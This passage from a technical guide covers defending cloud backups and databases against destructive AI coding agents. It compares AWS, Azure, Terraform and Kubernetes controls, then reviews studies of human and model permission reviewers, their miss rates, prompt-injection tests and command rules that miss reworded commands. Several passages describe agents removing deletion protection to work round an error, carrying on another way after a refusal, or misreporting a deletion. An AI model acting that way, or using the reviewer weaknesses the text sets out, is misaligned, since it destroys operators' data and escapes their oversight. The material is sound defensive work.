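*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes further ways to lose backups. If a store keeps a fixed number of backups, an attacker can flood it with corrupted copies that replace the good ones. An agent could cause the same loss by accident, for instance by repeatedly restarting a backup job against an empty database. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead. It also warns that an attacker can block access to backups without deleting them, by removing every account that has access.

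Encryption keys need particular care because one key may protect both a database and its backups. AWS deletes a key only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. Nobody can use the key during this period, but an administrator can cancel the deletion. AWS customers can also set an alarm that goes off if a program tries to use the key during the wait. Once the period ends, not even AWS can restore the key.

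### Credentials and access policies

The cloud service receives a request for the same operation, such as `DeleteVolume`, whether the agent uses `aws`, `curl` or a Python script. A control at the service therefore doesn't depend on how the command is worded, unlike a deny rule in the agent program.

The simplest such control is a credential without deletion rights. AWS services deny every request unless a policy allows it (AWS, 2025), so an engineer only has to leave those rights out. The exception is the root user, the account owner's login, which has full access.

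Leaving a right out is weaker than forbidding it. A bucket can have its own access policy, and if that policy grants a right directly to the agent's user or session, AWS may allow the request even though the agent's own policy doesn't mention it. Someone may also give the agent a broader policy later. An explicit denial holds in both cases, because AWS looks for denials first and a single one settles the matter. An engineer could attach this policy to the agent's role:

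```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "ec2:DeleteVolume",
      "ec2:DeleteSnapshot",
      "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
      "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
      "s3:DeleteBucket",
      "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
      "s3:PutBucketVersioning",
      "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration",
      "backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint",
      "backup:DeleteBackupVault",
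      "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion"
    ],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

`PutLifecycleConfiguration` is on the list because a lifecycle rule can make S3, Amazon's object storage, delete files once they reach a certain age. The list isn't complete, and it doesn't stop an agent from dropping a table, because that command goes to the database under the database's own login. The agent must also have no right to edit policies, or it could remove the denial. The policy covers only this role, so an agent that finds another credential gains that credential's rights. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains rights beyond those its owner intended, among the risks of AI agents.

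A company with several AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and enforce the denial at that level with a service control policy, which limits the rights that anyone in a member account can have. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the policy restricts even administrators with full rights and the member account's root user. Because the limit applies to people too, the company has to exempt a role that engineers can use for planned deletions and that the agent can't assume.

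These policies don't affect the management account, which runs the organisation, or the special roles through which AWS services act. They also don't restrict users outside the organisation who have access through a bucket's own policy. Whoever controls the management account can remove the policies. Disabling this policy type there detaches all of them, and enabling it again doesn't reattach them. No agent should therefore hold a credential for that account.

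### Deletion protection on databases

Each database in RDS, Amazon's managed database service, has a deletion protection setting. While it is on, AWS refuses to delete the database, whether the request comes from the web console, the command line or the API (AWS, *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection*, 2018). The setting is on by default for databases created in the console (AWS, *Deleting a DB instance*). Agents usually create databases through commands or Terraform, so an engineer should set it explicitly there.

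Anyone with permission to modify the database can turn off deletion protection without interrupting service. Resizing uses the same operation, so an agent allowed to resize the database may also be able to remove the protection. The setting stops accidental deletions, but an agent that tries to work around the error needs only one extra call to turn it off. Explicitly denying `DeleteDBInstance` blocks the deletion even if the agent does this.

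A deletion request can also skip the final snapshot and tell AWS not to keep the automated backups. AWS then deletes the automated backups in the same region, and nobody can recover them from there. Manual snapshots survive, and so do automated backups copied to another region. Recovery through AWS support, which saved DataTalks.Club, might be possible for up to six days.

### Locks that last until a set date

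An immutable backup is a copy that nobody can change or delete until a set date. S3 offers this through Object Lock, which works only in buckets that keep earlier versions of each file. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes.

In governance mode, deleting a locked version requires the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission and an extra header in the request. The web console adds the header automatically, so a person with the permission can delete a locked version there without meaning to override anything. In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete the version or shorten its retention period. The only way to remove it early is to delete the AWS account.

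AWS rejects a request to delete a specific locked version of a file. If the request names only the file, AWS reports success and adds a delete marker, which hides the file but leaves the locked version in place. An agent would probably report that it had deleted the file, and applications that need the file might fail, but an engineer could still recover the data. Object Lock also offers a legal hold with no end date. Any user with permission to set legal holds can also remove them, so a hold gives little protection against an agent with broad S3 permissions.

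AWS Backup stores backups from several services in vaults. Its Vault Lock feature applies the same two modes to a whole vault. Users with sufficient rights can remove a governance lock. A compliance lock starts with a grace period of at least three days, during which the customer can remove it. After that, according to AWS, neither the customer nor AWS can change the lock or delete the vault while it holds backups.

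Leaving out `--changeable-for-days` on the command line creates the weaker governance lock. AWS reports a vault as locked even during the grace period, so an engineer also has to check the date on which the lock becomes permanent. The lock needs a minimum retention period too. Without one, an agent could change the backup schedule so that new backups expire after a day.

Vault Lock doesn't guarantee that a restore will always work. Disabling the machine image behind a server backup blocks restores until someone enables it again. Closing the account also defeats the lock, because AWS suspends the account for 90 days with the backups intact and then deletes the vault's contents.

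A mistake in setting a compliance lock can be permanent. For example, if a locked vault contains backups with no expiry date, the company keeps paying for them indefinitely. A person should therefore create these locks, not an agent. In S3, anyone who can set a retention period can also extend it, but an administrator can cap the periods that a bucket accepts.

### Soft delete and a second approver

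A soft delete is a deletion that someone can reverse for a set period. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default, and customers can extend this to 180. The first 14 days are free, so a customer who chooses 60 days pays for 46 days of storage.

Azure now enforces soft delete on Recovery Services vaults in five regions, including North Europe and East US 2, for all versions of its programming interface. In its other public regions, enforcement is still in preview. The web portal there doesn't allow soft delete to be turned off, but older versions of the programming interface can still turn it off and then delete backups immediately. This is a risk with agents because they mostly work through commands and service calls, and the machine may have an old version of the command-line program. In those regions, it is sensible to add the always-on setting, which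 makes the retention period irreversible according to Microsoft's *Enable soft delete and immutable vaults*.

Some copies have less protection. Azure keeps snapshots of disks and virtual machines for quick restores, and users can delete these directly before the soft-delete period ends. Soft delete doesn't yet cover operational backups of blobs (Azure's stored objects) or Azure file shares.

Soft delete also depends on someone noticing the deletion in time. The NCSC points out that an attacker can soft-delete every backup and wait for the recovery period to run out. Users notice a missing database within minutes, but a missing backup may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. The NCSC therefore wants alerts for mass deletions, stopped backups and changes to retention, sent through a channel that works even if the customer's own systems are down.

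Azure can also require a second person's approval. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes the procedure. A security administrator creates an object called a Resource Guard, and the backup administrator links the backup vault to it. Azure then rejects critical operations on the vault unless the requester also has rights on the guard. To delete backups, the backup administrator requests a temporary role, which the security administrator grants and later removes. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* notes that without this arrangement, one administrator can stop backups and delete their data immediately.

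This is much stronger than a prompt in the agent program, because the approver works outside the session and holds a separate credential. The guard always protects against turning off soft delete or removing the guard itself, but the company has to check what else it covers, because protection against deleting backups, shortening retention or disabling immutability is optional. The guard doesn't protect live data. Approval also grants a role for a period of time rather than for one request, so an agent using the backup administrator's credential during that period could carry out other critical operations too.

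The NCSC would go further and forbid all destructive requests from customer accounts, including accounts that programs use. The customer and the backup service would agree in advance on a separate channel for exceptions. An agent can't get past such a refusal with any credential it finds on the customer's machines.

### Settings in Terraform and Kubernetes

If an engineer adds `prevent_destroy = true` to the description of a resource in Terraform, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that resource, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. This would probably have stopped the `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club if the Terraform files still described the database. The setting also covers a case that a deny rule for `terraform destroy` misses. Terraform can't make some changes in place, so an ordinary `terraform apply` may delete a database and create an empty replacement.

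Terraform reads the `prevent_destroy` setting from the configuration files and doesn't save it in its state file. If an agent removes the database's whole entry while tidying the files, the setting disappears too, and the next apply destroys the database. The agent could also delete the database directly through AWS. HashiCorp advises using the setting sparingly because it blocks some legitimate changes, but names databases and storage as suitable cases.

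In Kubernetes, the reclaim policy determines what happens to a disk after someone deletes the storage claim. According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, volumes that the cluster creates on demand take this policy from their storage class, which defaults to `Delete`. Under `Retain`, Kubernetes keeps the disk and its data until an administrator cleans them up by hand. *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* gives a single command that switches an existing volume to `Retain`, and the same command can switch it back. Changing the policy requires rights over the volume, which belongs to the whole cluster, so an agent with rights in only one namespace can delete the claim but can't change the policy.

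Kubernetes also postpones deleting a claim while a pod is using it. The database keeps running and the claim shows the status `Terminating`. Under the `Delete` policy, the disk may disappear days later, when somebody stops the pod for an unrelated reason.

### The controls compared

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential without deletion rights | Deletion with that credential | Rights from a resource's own policy; other credentials | Anyone who can grant it rights |
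| Explicit denial in AWS | The listed operations, despite any allow | Unlisted operations; commands inside a database | Anyone who can edit the policy |
| RDS deletion protection | Deletion of the database | Emptying its tables; deleting its snapshots | Anyone who can modify the database |
| Object Lock, governance mode | Deletion of locked versions by most users | Delete markers that hide files | Users with the bypass permission |
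| Object Lock, compliance mode | Deletion of locked versions by any user | Delete markers; deletion of the account | Nobody before the set date |
| Vault Lock, governance mode | Early deletion of backups | Removal of the lock | Users with sufficient rights |
| Vault Lock, compliance mode | Early deletion of backups by any user | Backups with short expiry dates; closure of the account | Nobody after the grace period |
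| Azure soft delete | Immediate loss of deleted backups | Some snapshots; deletions that nobody notices in time | Nobody where Azure fully enforces it; elsewhere, users of older interfaces |
| Azure multi-user authorisation | Critical changes by one administrator | The live data; operations the company left out | The backup administrator, with the security administrator's approval |
| Terraform `prevent_destroy` | Terraform plans that destroy the resource | Removal of its entry; deletion outside Terraform | Anyone who can edit the files |
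| Kubernetes `Retain` | Loss of the disk along with its claim | Deletion of the disk at the provider | Anyone who can edit the volume |

For a small team on AWS, the explicit denial is probably the best place to start, because it covers many operations and costs nothing. A compliance lock on at least one set of backups protects that set if the agent finds a more powerful credential. `prevent_destroy` and `Retain` take minutes to set, but an agent with broad rights can undo either.

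### Copies that no credential can reach

CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* recommends keeping offline, encrypted backups of critical data and regularly testing whether they can be restored. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, and many variants also look for backups within reach and delete or encrypt them. An agent with an administrator's credential can reach the same backups, and although it seldom looks for backups to destroy, a prompt injection could direct it to them.

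No command can delete the contents of a disconnected disk. Offline copies do tend to be older, and people forget to make them. But if the offline copy fails one time in ten, the earlier figures give a 0.2% chance per year of losing both it and the live data. That is a fifth of the risk with the more reliable backup, which is deleted in half of all losses of live data.

The UK's Department for Education recommends the 3-2-1 rule, which means keeping three copies of data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. It lists accidental deletion among the risks the rule reduces, and passes on the NCSC's advice to disconnect at least one backup. For companies that work entirely in the cloud, CISA suggests considering a second provider, in case a problem affects every account with the first. A second provider protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't get credentials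 for it.

TechTarget also highlights the warning in CISA's guidance that automated cloud backups may not be enough once an attacker has encrypted the local files. An agent's mistake can cause a similar problem. If the agent empties a table on Monday and nobody notices, that night's automatic backup records an empty table. The company also needs to keep older versions for longer than such an error is likely to go unnoticed.

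### Objections to refusing outright

The refusal means companies keep paying for storage they don't need. An agent can still help by listing unused volumes and their prices so that a person can delete them in one go. For routine backups, people can set expiry rules in advance. The NCSC gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year, which comes to about 42 copies instead of 365. The service deletes expired copies on schedule, so the agent needs no deletion rights.

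Legal duties to erase data are harder to reconcile with the refusal. European law, for instance, lets people ask a company to erase their personal data and usually gives the company a month to respond. Most requests concern one person's records, so an agent can use an application function that deletes only those records, and destroying the store that contains them can stay in the deny tier.

Backups complicate erasure because a compliance lock preserves the person's records until it expires. The company can keep the lock short and list the people it has erased, so that it can delete their records again after restoring a backup. It could also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Destroying keys then becomes routine, and it should require two people, because a key destroyed by mistake might be one that protects everyone's data.

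Regulations can also conflict over immutable storage. CISA warns that it doesn't meet the requirements of some regulations, while AWS offers Object Lock to firms whose regulators require records that nobody can alter. A company should settle the retention period with its lawyers before it turns on compliance mode, since nobody can shorten it afterwards.

Refusing these deletions makes little sense in disposable test environments, and a separate test account makes the exception easy to enforce. On AWS, the company can attach the organisation's deny policy to the production accounts but not to the test account. The same `DeleteVolume` request then succeeds in the test account and fails in production, without the agent having to judge which environment it is in.

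Some companies use agents to clean up resources. Such an agent could label resources for removal, and an expiry rule written by a person could delete them after 30 days. The company has to treat permission to apply that label as permission to delete, because a wrong label eventually destroys the resource. It needs an alert whenever the agent labels something, and a person who reads the alerts before the 30 days are up.

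With soft delete, the company can give such an agent more freedom. If the provider keeps deleted data for two weeks and the agent can't shorten that period or purge the data, a wrong deletion causes only an interruption and some repair work. This lowers the expected loss in the cost comparison, so the ask tier may be enough. For large or unusual deletions, the company can add a second approver at the provider. The deny tier would still cover permanent purges, changes to the recovery period and the deletion of any copy that soft delete doesn't protect.

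## Studies of how well people and models review requests

### What approval records show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude describes a whole piece of work and asks for approval before starting.

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as `python`, which permits nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Of all users, 62% had tried the mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive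 sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because it also depends on how many requests are harmful. If 3 requests in 100 are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those three and approves 97%. Someone who refuses three at random without reading them also approves 97%, but lets nearly all the harmful ones through. There is some evidence that most approvals are correct. When Trębacz and colleagues ran OpenAI's reviewing model on requests that users inside the company had approved, it approved 99.1% of them.

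The 39% figure for plans is just as hard to interpret, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design. It shows that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking rollbacks (changes that someone later has to undo) alongside approvals. If people approve more requests unchanged while rollbacks also rise, the agent shouldn't get more freedom. Interruptions are another sign of attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. This approach is sensible for supervising an hour of coding but offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

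### An experiment with planted commands

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested its model reviewer on the same commands.

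People stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the model stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures for where they disagreed allow a full comparison:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the model would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. People stopped 5% of the commands that the model missed, compared with 15% of the rest. Separation of privilege works best when the two reviewers make different mistakes, but here they mostly missed the same commands.

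The results also fit approval fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the planted command at random. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low average, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

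With so many testers, chance alone gives the 13.6% an uncertainty range of only about 12% to 16%. The study's design is a bigger source of doubt. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the result when it made that product's reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose, so they probably approved commands more readily than an engineer would when the target was the company's database. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them approve less readily. A reviewer can also catch almost any harmful command by refusing a large share of all commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless ones the testers and the model refused in these sessions.

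The day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepted in a blog post that the model is better than constant confirmation prompts. He noted that it still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. The gap between the testers' 13.6% and the model's 89% is probably too wide for the study's flaws to reverse, but engineers protecting their own systems could do considerably better than the testers did.

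### How a model reviewer works

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As a result, a reviewing model now makes most of the decisions users used to make at a prompt.

Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Read-only tools, narrowly allowed commands and edits to project files never reach the reviewer. The reviewer handles the rest, including other shell commands and calls to outside services.

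Review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict on whether to block the action, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't block, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so the model does it only for the few actions that look suspicious.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
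|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepted this because users would go back to skipping the checks if the agent stopped at every twelfth harmless action.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted text there. As a result, if an agent tries to delete job `abc123`, the reviewer can't see whether that ID came from a list of the user's own jobs. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and results. Showing it only tool calls reduced misses further, but it then blocked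 actions that users had plainly asked for.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to decide, or stops if the run is unattended.

### What the error rates mean

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. Wilson's method, a standard way of putting a range around a proportion from a small sample, gives the following with *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

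```
Centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                    = 0.196
Half-width = z × √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.102
```

The true miss rate could therefore be from about 9% to 30%. The 11% from the experiment with planted commands falls inside this range, although that experiment used different commands and a later version of the reviewer. The range accounts only for chance, not for how Anthropic chose the 52 actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample contains no overeager actions that everybody overlooked.

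Even with a low false-alarm rate, a reviewer can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistaken. An engineer who checks the blocked actions could therefore become as careless with them as with the original prompts.

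In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed, because it treated a loosely related remark as permission for the whole action. This is a serious weakness for infrastructure, where the only thing wrong with a command is often its target.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code operations tasks with a clear purpose but a vague target, scope or level of risk. Claude Code's reviewer let through most of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked many acceptable ones. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's figures to the harder tasks, not to an error in either measurement. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since the April test, so the results are better evidence about vague requests than about its current error rates. An engineer can avoid much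 of the problem by naming the exact resource.

Anthropic also compared harm in real use between manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

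These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. For example, the two modes would be equally safe if each had serious harm in 24 of 100,000 sessions. But if the systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode was also still optional then, so its users may have had different habits or done different work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands.

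Other evaluations tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried artificial attacks on the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation of prompt injection described earlier, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, those attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios, so the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones.

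### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review checks fewer actions than Anthropic's reviewer because it judges only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

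The reviewer is a second Codex agent. According to OpenAI, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. Anthropic withholds much of this material from its reviewer to keep an agent or an attacker from influencing the decision. OpenAI's reviewer is more exposed to this influence, but it can see where the agent got the name of a resource. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

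| Test of Auto-review | Dangerous cases denied |
|---|---|
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Artificial prompt injections | 99.3% |
| A hard set of monitoring cases, counting a denial at any point in the session | 96.1% |

The 99.3% covers attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say that when the reviewer let these extra cases through, it was mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. An infrastructure team might disagree, since some of those cases are the kind of action it most wants to stop.

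OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and Anthropic's stopped about 83%, but these figures don't show that OpenAI's is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, 5.83% of injection attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access. The sandbox may account for some of that improvement. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

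Both companies warn against treating their reviewers as a guarantee. OpenAI advises people who face too many reviews to adjust the sandbox and write narrow rules for routine commands, since a broad rule would also exempt dangerous commands from review.

### Independent research on permission prompts

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask so often that users were likely to stop reading, or to hand the decision to a model that users could barely inspect or control. In the Claude chatbot, for example, a tool set to "Needs approval" created an email draft without asking, because the software had inferred permission from the request. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. In Codex,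 users could switch the model reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

Michael and Roesner checked 21 proposed systems for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of a model. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents generally did better on this.

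Prompts also often give users too little information to judge a request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products rarely use more informative displays for shell commands, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files; some reports involved both. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

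Software developers describe themselves as fairly careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
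| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra rights more closely | 76.6% |

People tend to overstate their own diligence, and the experiment with planted commands suggests that some of these respondents do. The last row is more encouraging for infrastructure because it suggests that developers save their attention for the requests that matter, but they can only do that if they recognise destructive requests. Time pressure also makes careful review harder. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline planned to read nothing, test the result and release it.

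### When people do refuse

In two controlled studies, people refused harmful requests much more often than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the task, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading bank transactions.

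One group reviewed all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the seven excessive ones. A second group reviewed only the 10 actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven, and approved 46.1% of the excessive ones. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not visibly improve reviewers' decisions, at least in a study that took about 11 minutes.

Participants in a third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133. Yan can't say why this group approved more, because its members never saw prompts in the categories where they had chosen "never", and Yan added people to the group after the random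 assignment had ended. But choosing "ask" felt safer than it was, since participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, changed the prompt instead. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, judged twelve requests each, half of them harmful.

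| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and its arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

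Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of the final step, from a log to a stated consequence, is less certain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

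The refusal rates in these two studies range from 33% to 76%, against 13.6% in Anthropic's. One likely reason is that their participants met harmful requests more often, which gave them good reason to keep looking. At least 7 in 18 prompts were harmful in Yan's study, and half on average in Hossain's. Anthropic's testers met one harmful request in a whole session, which is closer to an engineer's experience, though real ones are probably rarer still. The absolute rates from the two smaller studies are therefore too optimistic for infrastructure work. The differences between Hossain's four prompts are more likely to carry over, because all four groups saw the same proportion of harmful requests.

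### Which requests should reach a person

When Anthropic published the experiment with planted commands, it still advised people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice makes sense only if these reviews are rare enough for the engineer to stop and read each request, rather than click through it in the middle of other work, and if the request contains enough information to judge the change.

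How carefully a person can review requests depends on how many there are. With the most effective prompt, the volunteers spent 33 seconds on each request. At that rate, a person would need more than six and a half hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration, but only about four minutes to review seven.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated permission prompts on the assumption that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. This is consistent with the result for Yan's second group, where a shorter list of prompts didn't by itself make people refuse more often.

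Within the ask tier, a person should review requests where a mistake would do serious harm and the answer depends on something the software can't look up, such as whether the finance team is closing the month's accounts. On present evidence, a model is the better reviewer for the rest.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, has a policy of this kind. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Submitting a job always requires confirmation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. Writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where an agent could change its own permissions, also always requires confirmation. An engineer can get a similar result in Claude Code by writing ask rules for a few operations, such as `terraform apply`, and leaving the rest to auto mode.

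The prompt should then answer the questions the engineer would otherwise have to investigate. For an agent that wants to resize a database, it might look like this:

```
You asked:    "Make the orders database faster before Friday"
Command:      aws rds modify-db-instance
                --db-instance-identifier orders-prod
                --db-instance-class db.r6g.2xlarge
                --apply-immediately
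Target:       orders-prod, production account, used by 4 services
Effect:       Restarts the database; orders fail for several minutes
To undo:      Resize again, with a second restart
Not checked:  Whether a backup is running
```

Many current prompts would show only the command. The first line lets the engineer compare the action with the request, which didn't include an instruction to do it immediately. The agent program should get the target and the effect from the cloud service, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging will repeat the mistake in its description. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the command changes after approval, and stating when evidence is missing. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to state whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation for irreversible actions.

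Model reviewers also do better when they can see a command's effects. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file not named in the command. They ran each command in a disposable copy of the project and gave the reviewing model a short report of what had changed. In a test with matched pairs of harmful and harmless commands, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones without the report and 1.0% with it. With the report, it also let fewer harmful ones through. This method can't test the deletion of a cloud volume, because the effect is outside the copy. The closest equivalent for infrastructure is a preview from the tool itself, such as a saved Terraform plan.

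The engineer also needs more than one way to refuse. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. For the resize, the engineer might mean "not during business hours" or "don't change this database at all". A prompt with a single Deny button records neither, so the agent may soon propose another command that causes the same restart.

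## The limits of matching command text

A permission rule can miss a reworded request, just as a refusal at a prompt can. The agent program compares the rule with a command's text, but the harm depends on what the command does, and many differently worded commands can do the same thing.

A harmless example is OpenAI's sample Codex rule that requires a prompt before any command beginning with `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change. The rule doesn't cover `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, which makes the same kind of request, because an option comes before `view`. OpenAI lists this form in the rule as one that doesn't match.

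This miss does little harm because the command stays in Codex's sandbox. If a rule is the only protection a database has, a similar miss lets a command that deletes it run.

The same command text can also have different effects, as `terraform apply` does when the files it reads change. Computer scientists proved in the 1950s that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will have a given effect, so no checker can solve this completely. A checker can still be right about most commands and ask about the rest.

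### Where text and effect come apart

Command-line programs usually accept the same request in several forms, so Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments fragile. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a guide to the agents in the code editor VS Code, describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". VS Code also parses commands for the zsh and fish shells with a grammar written for bash, so it can misread syntax that differs from bash's.

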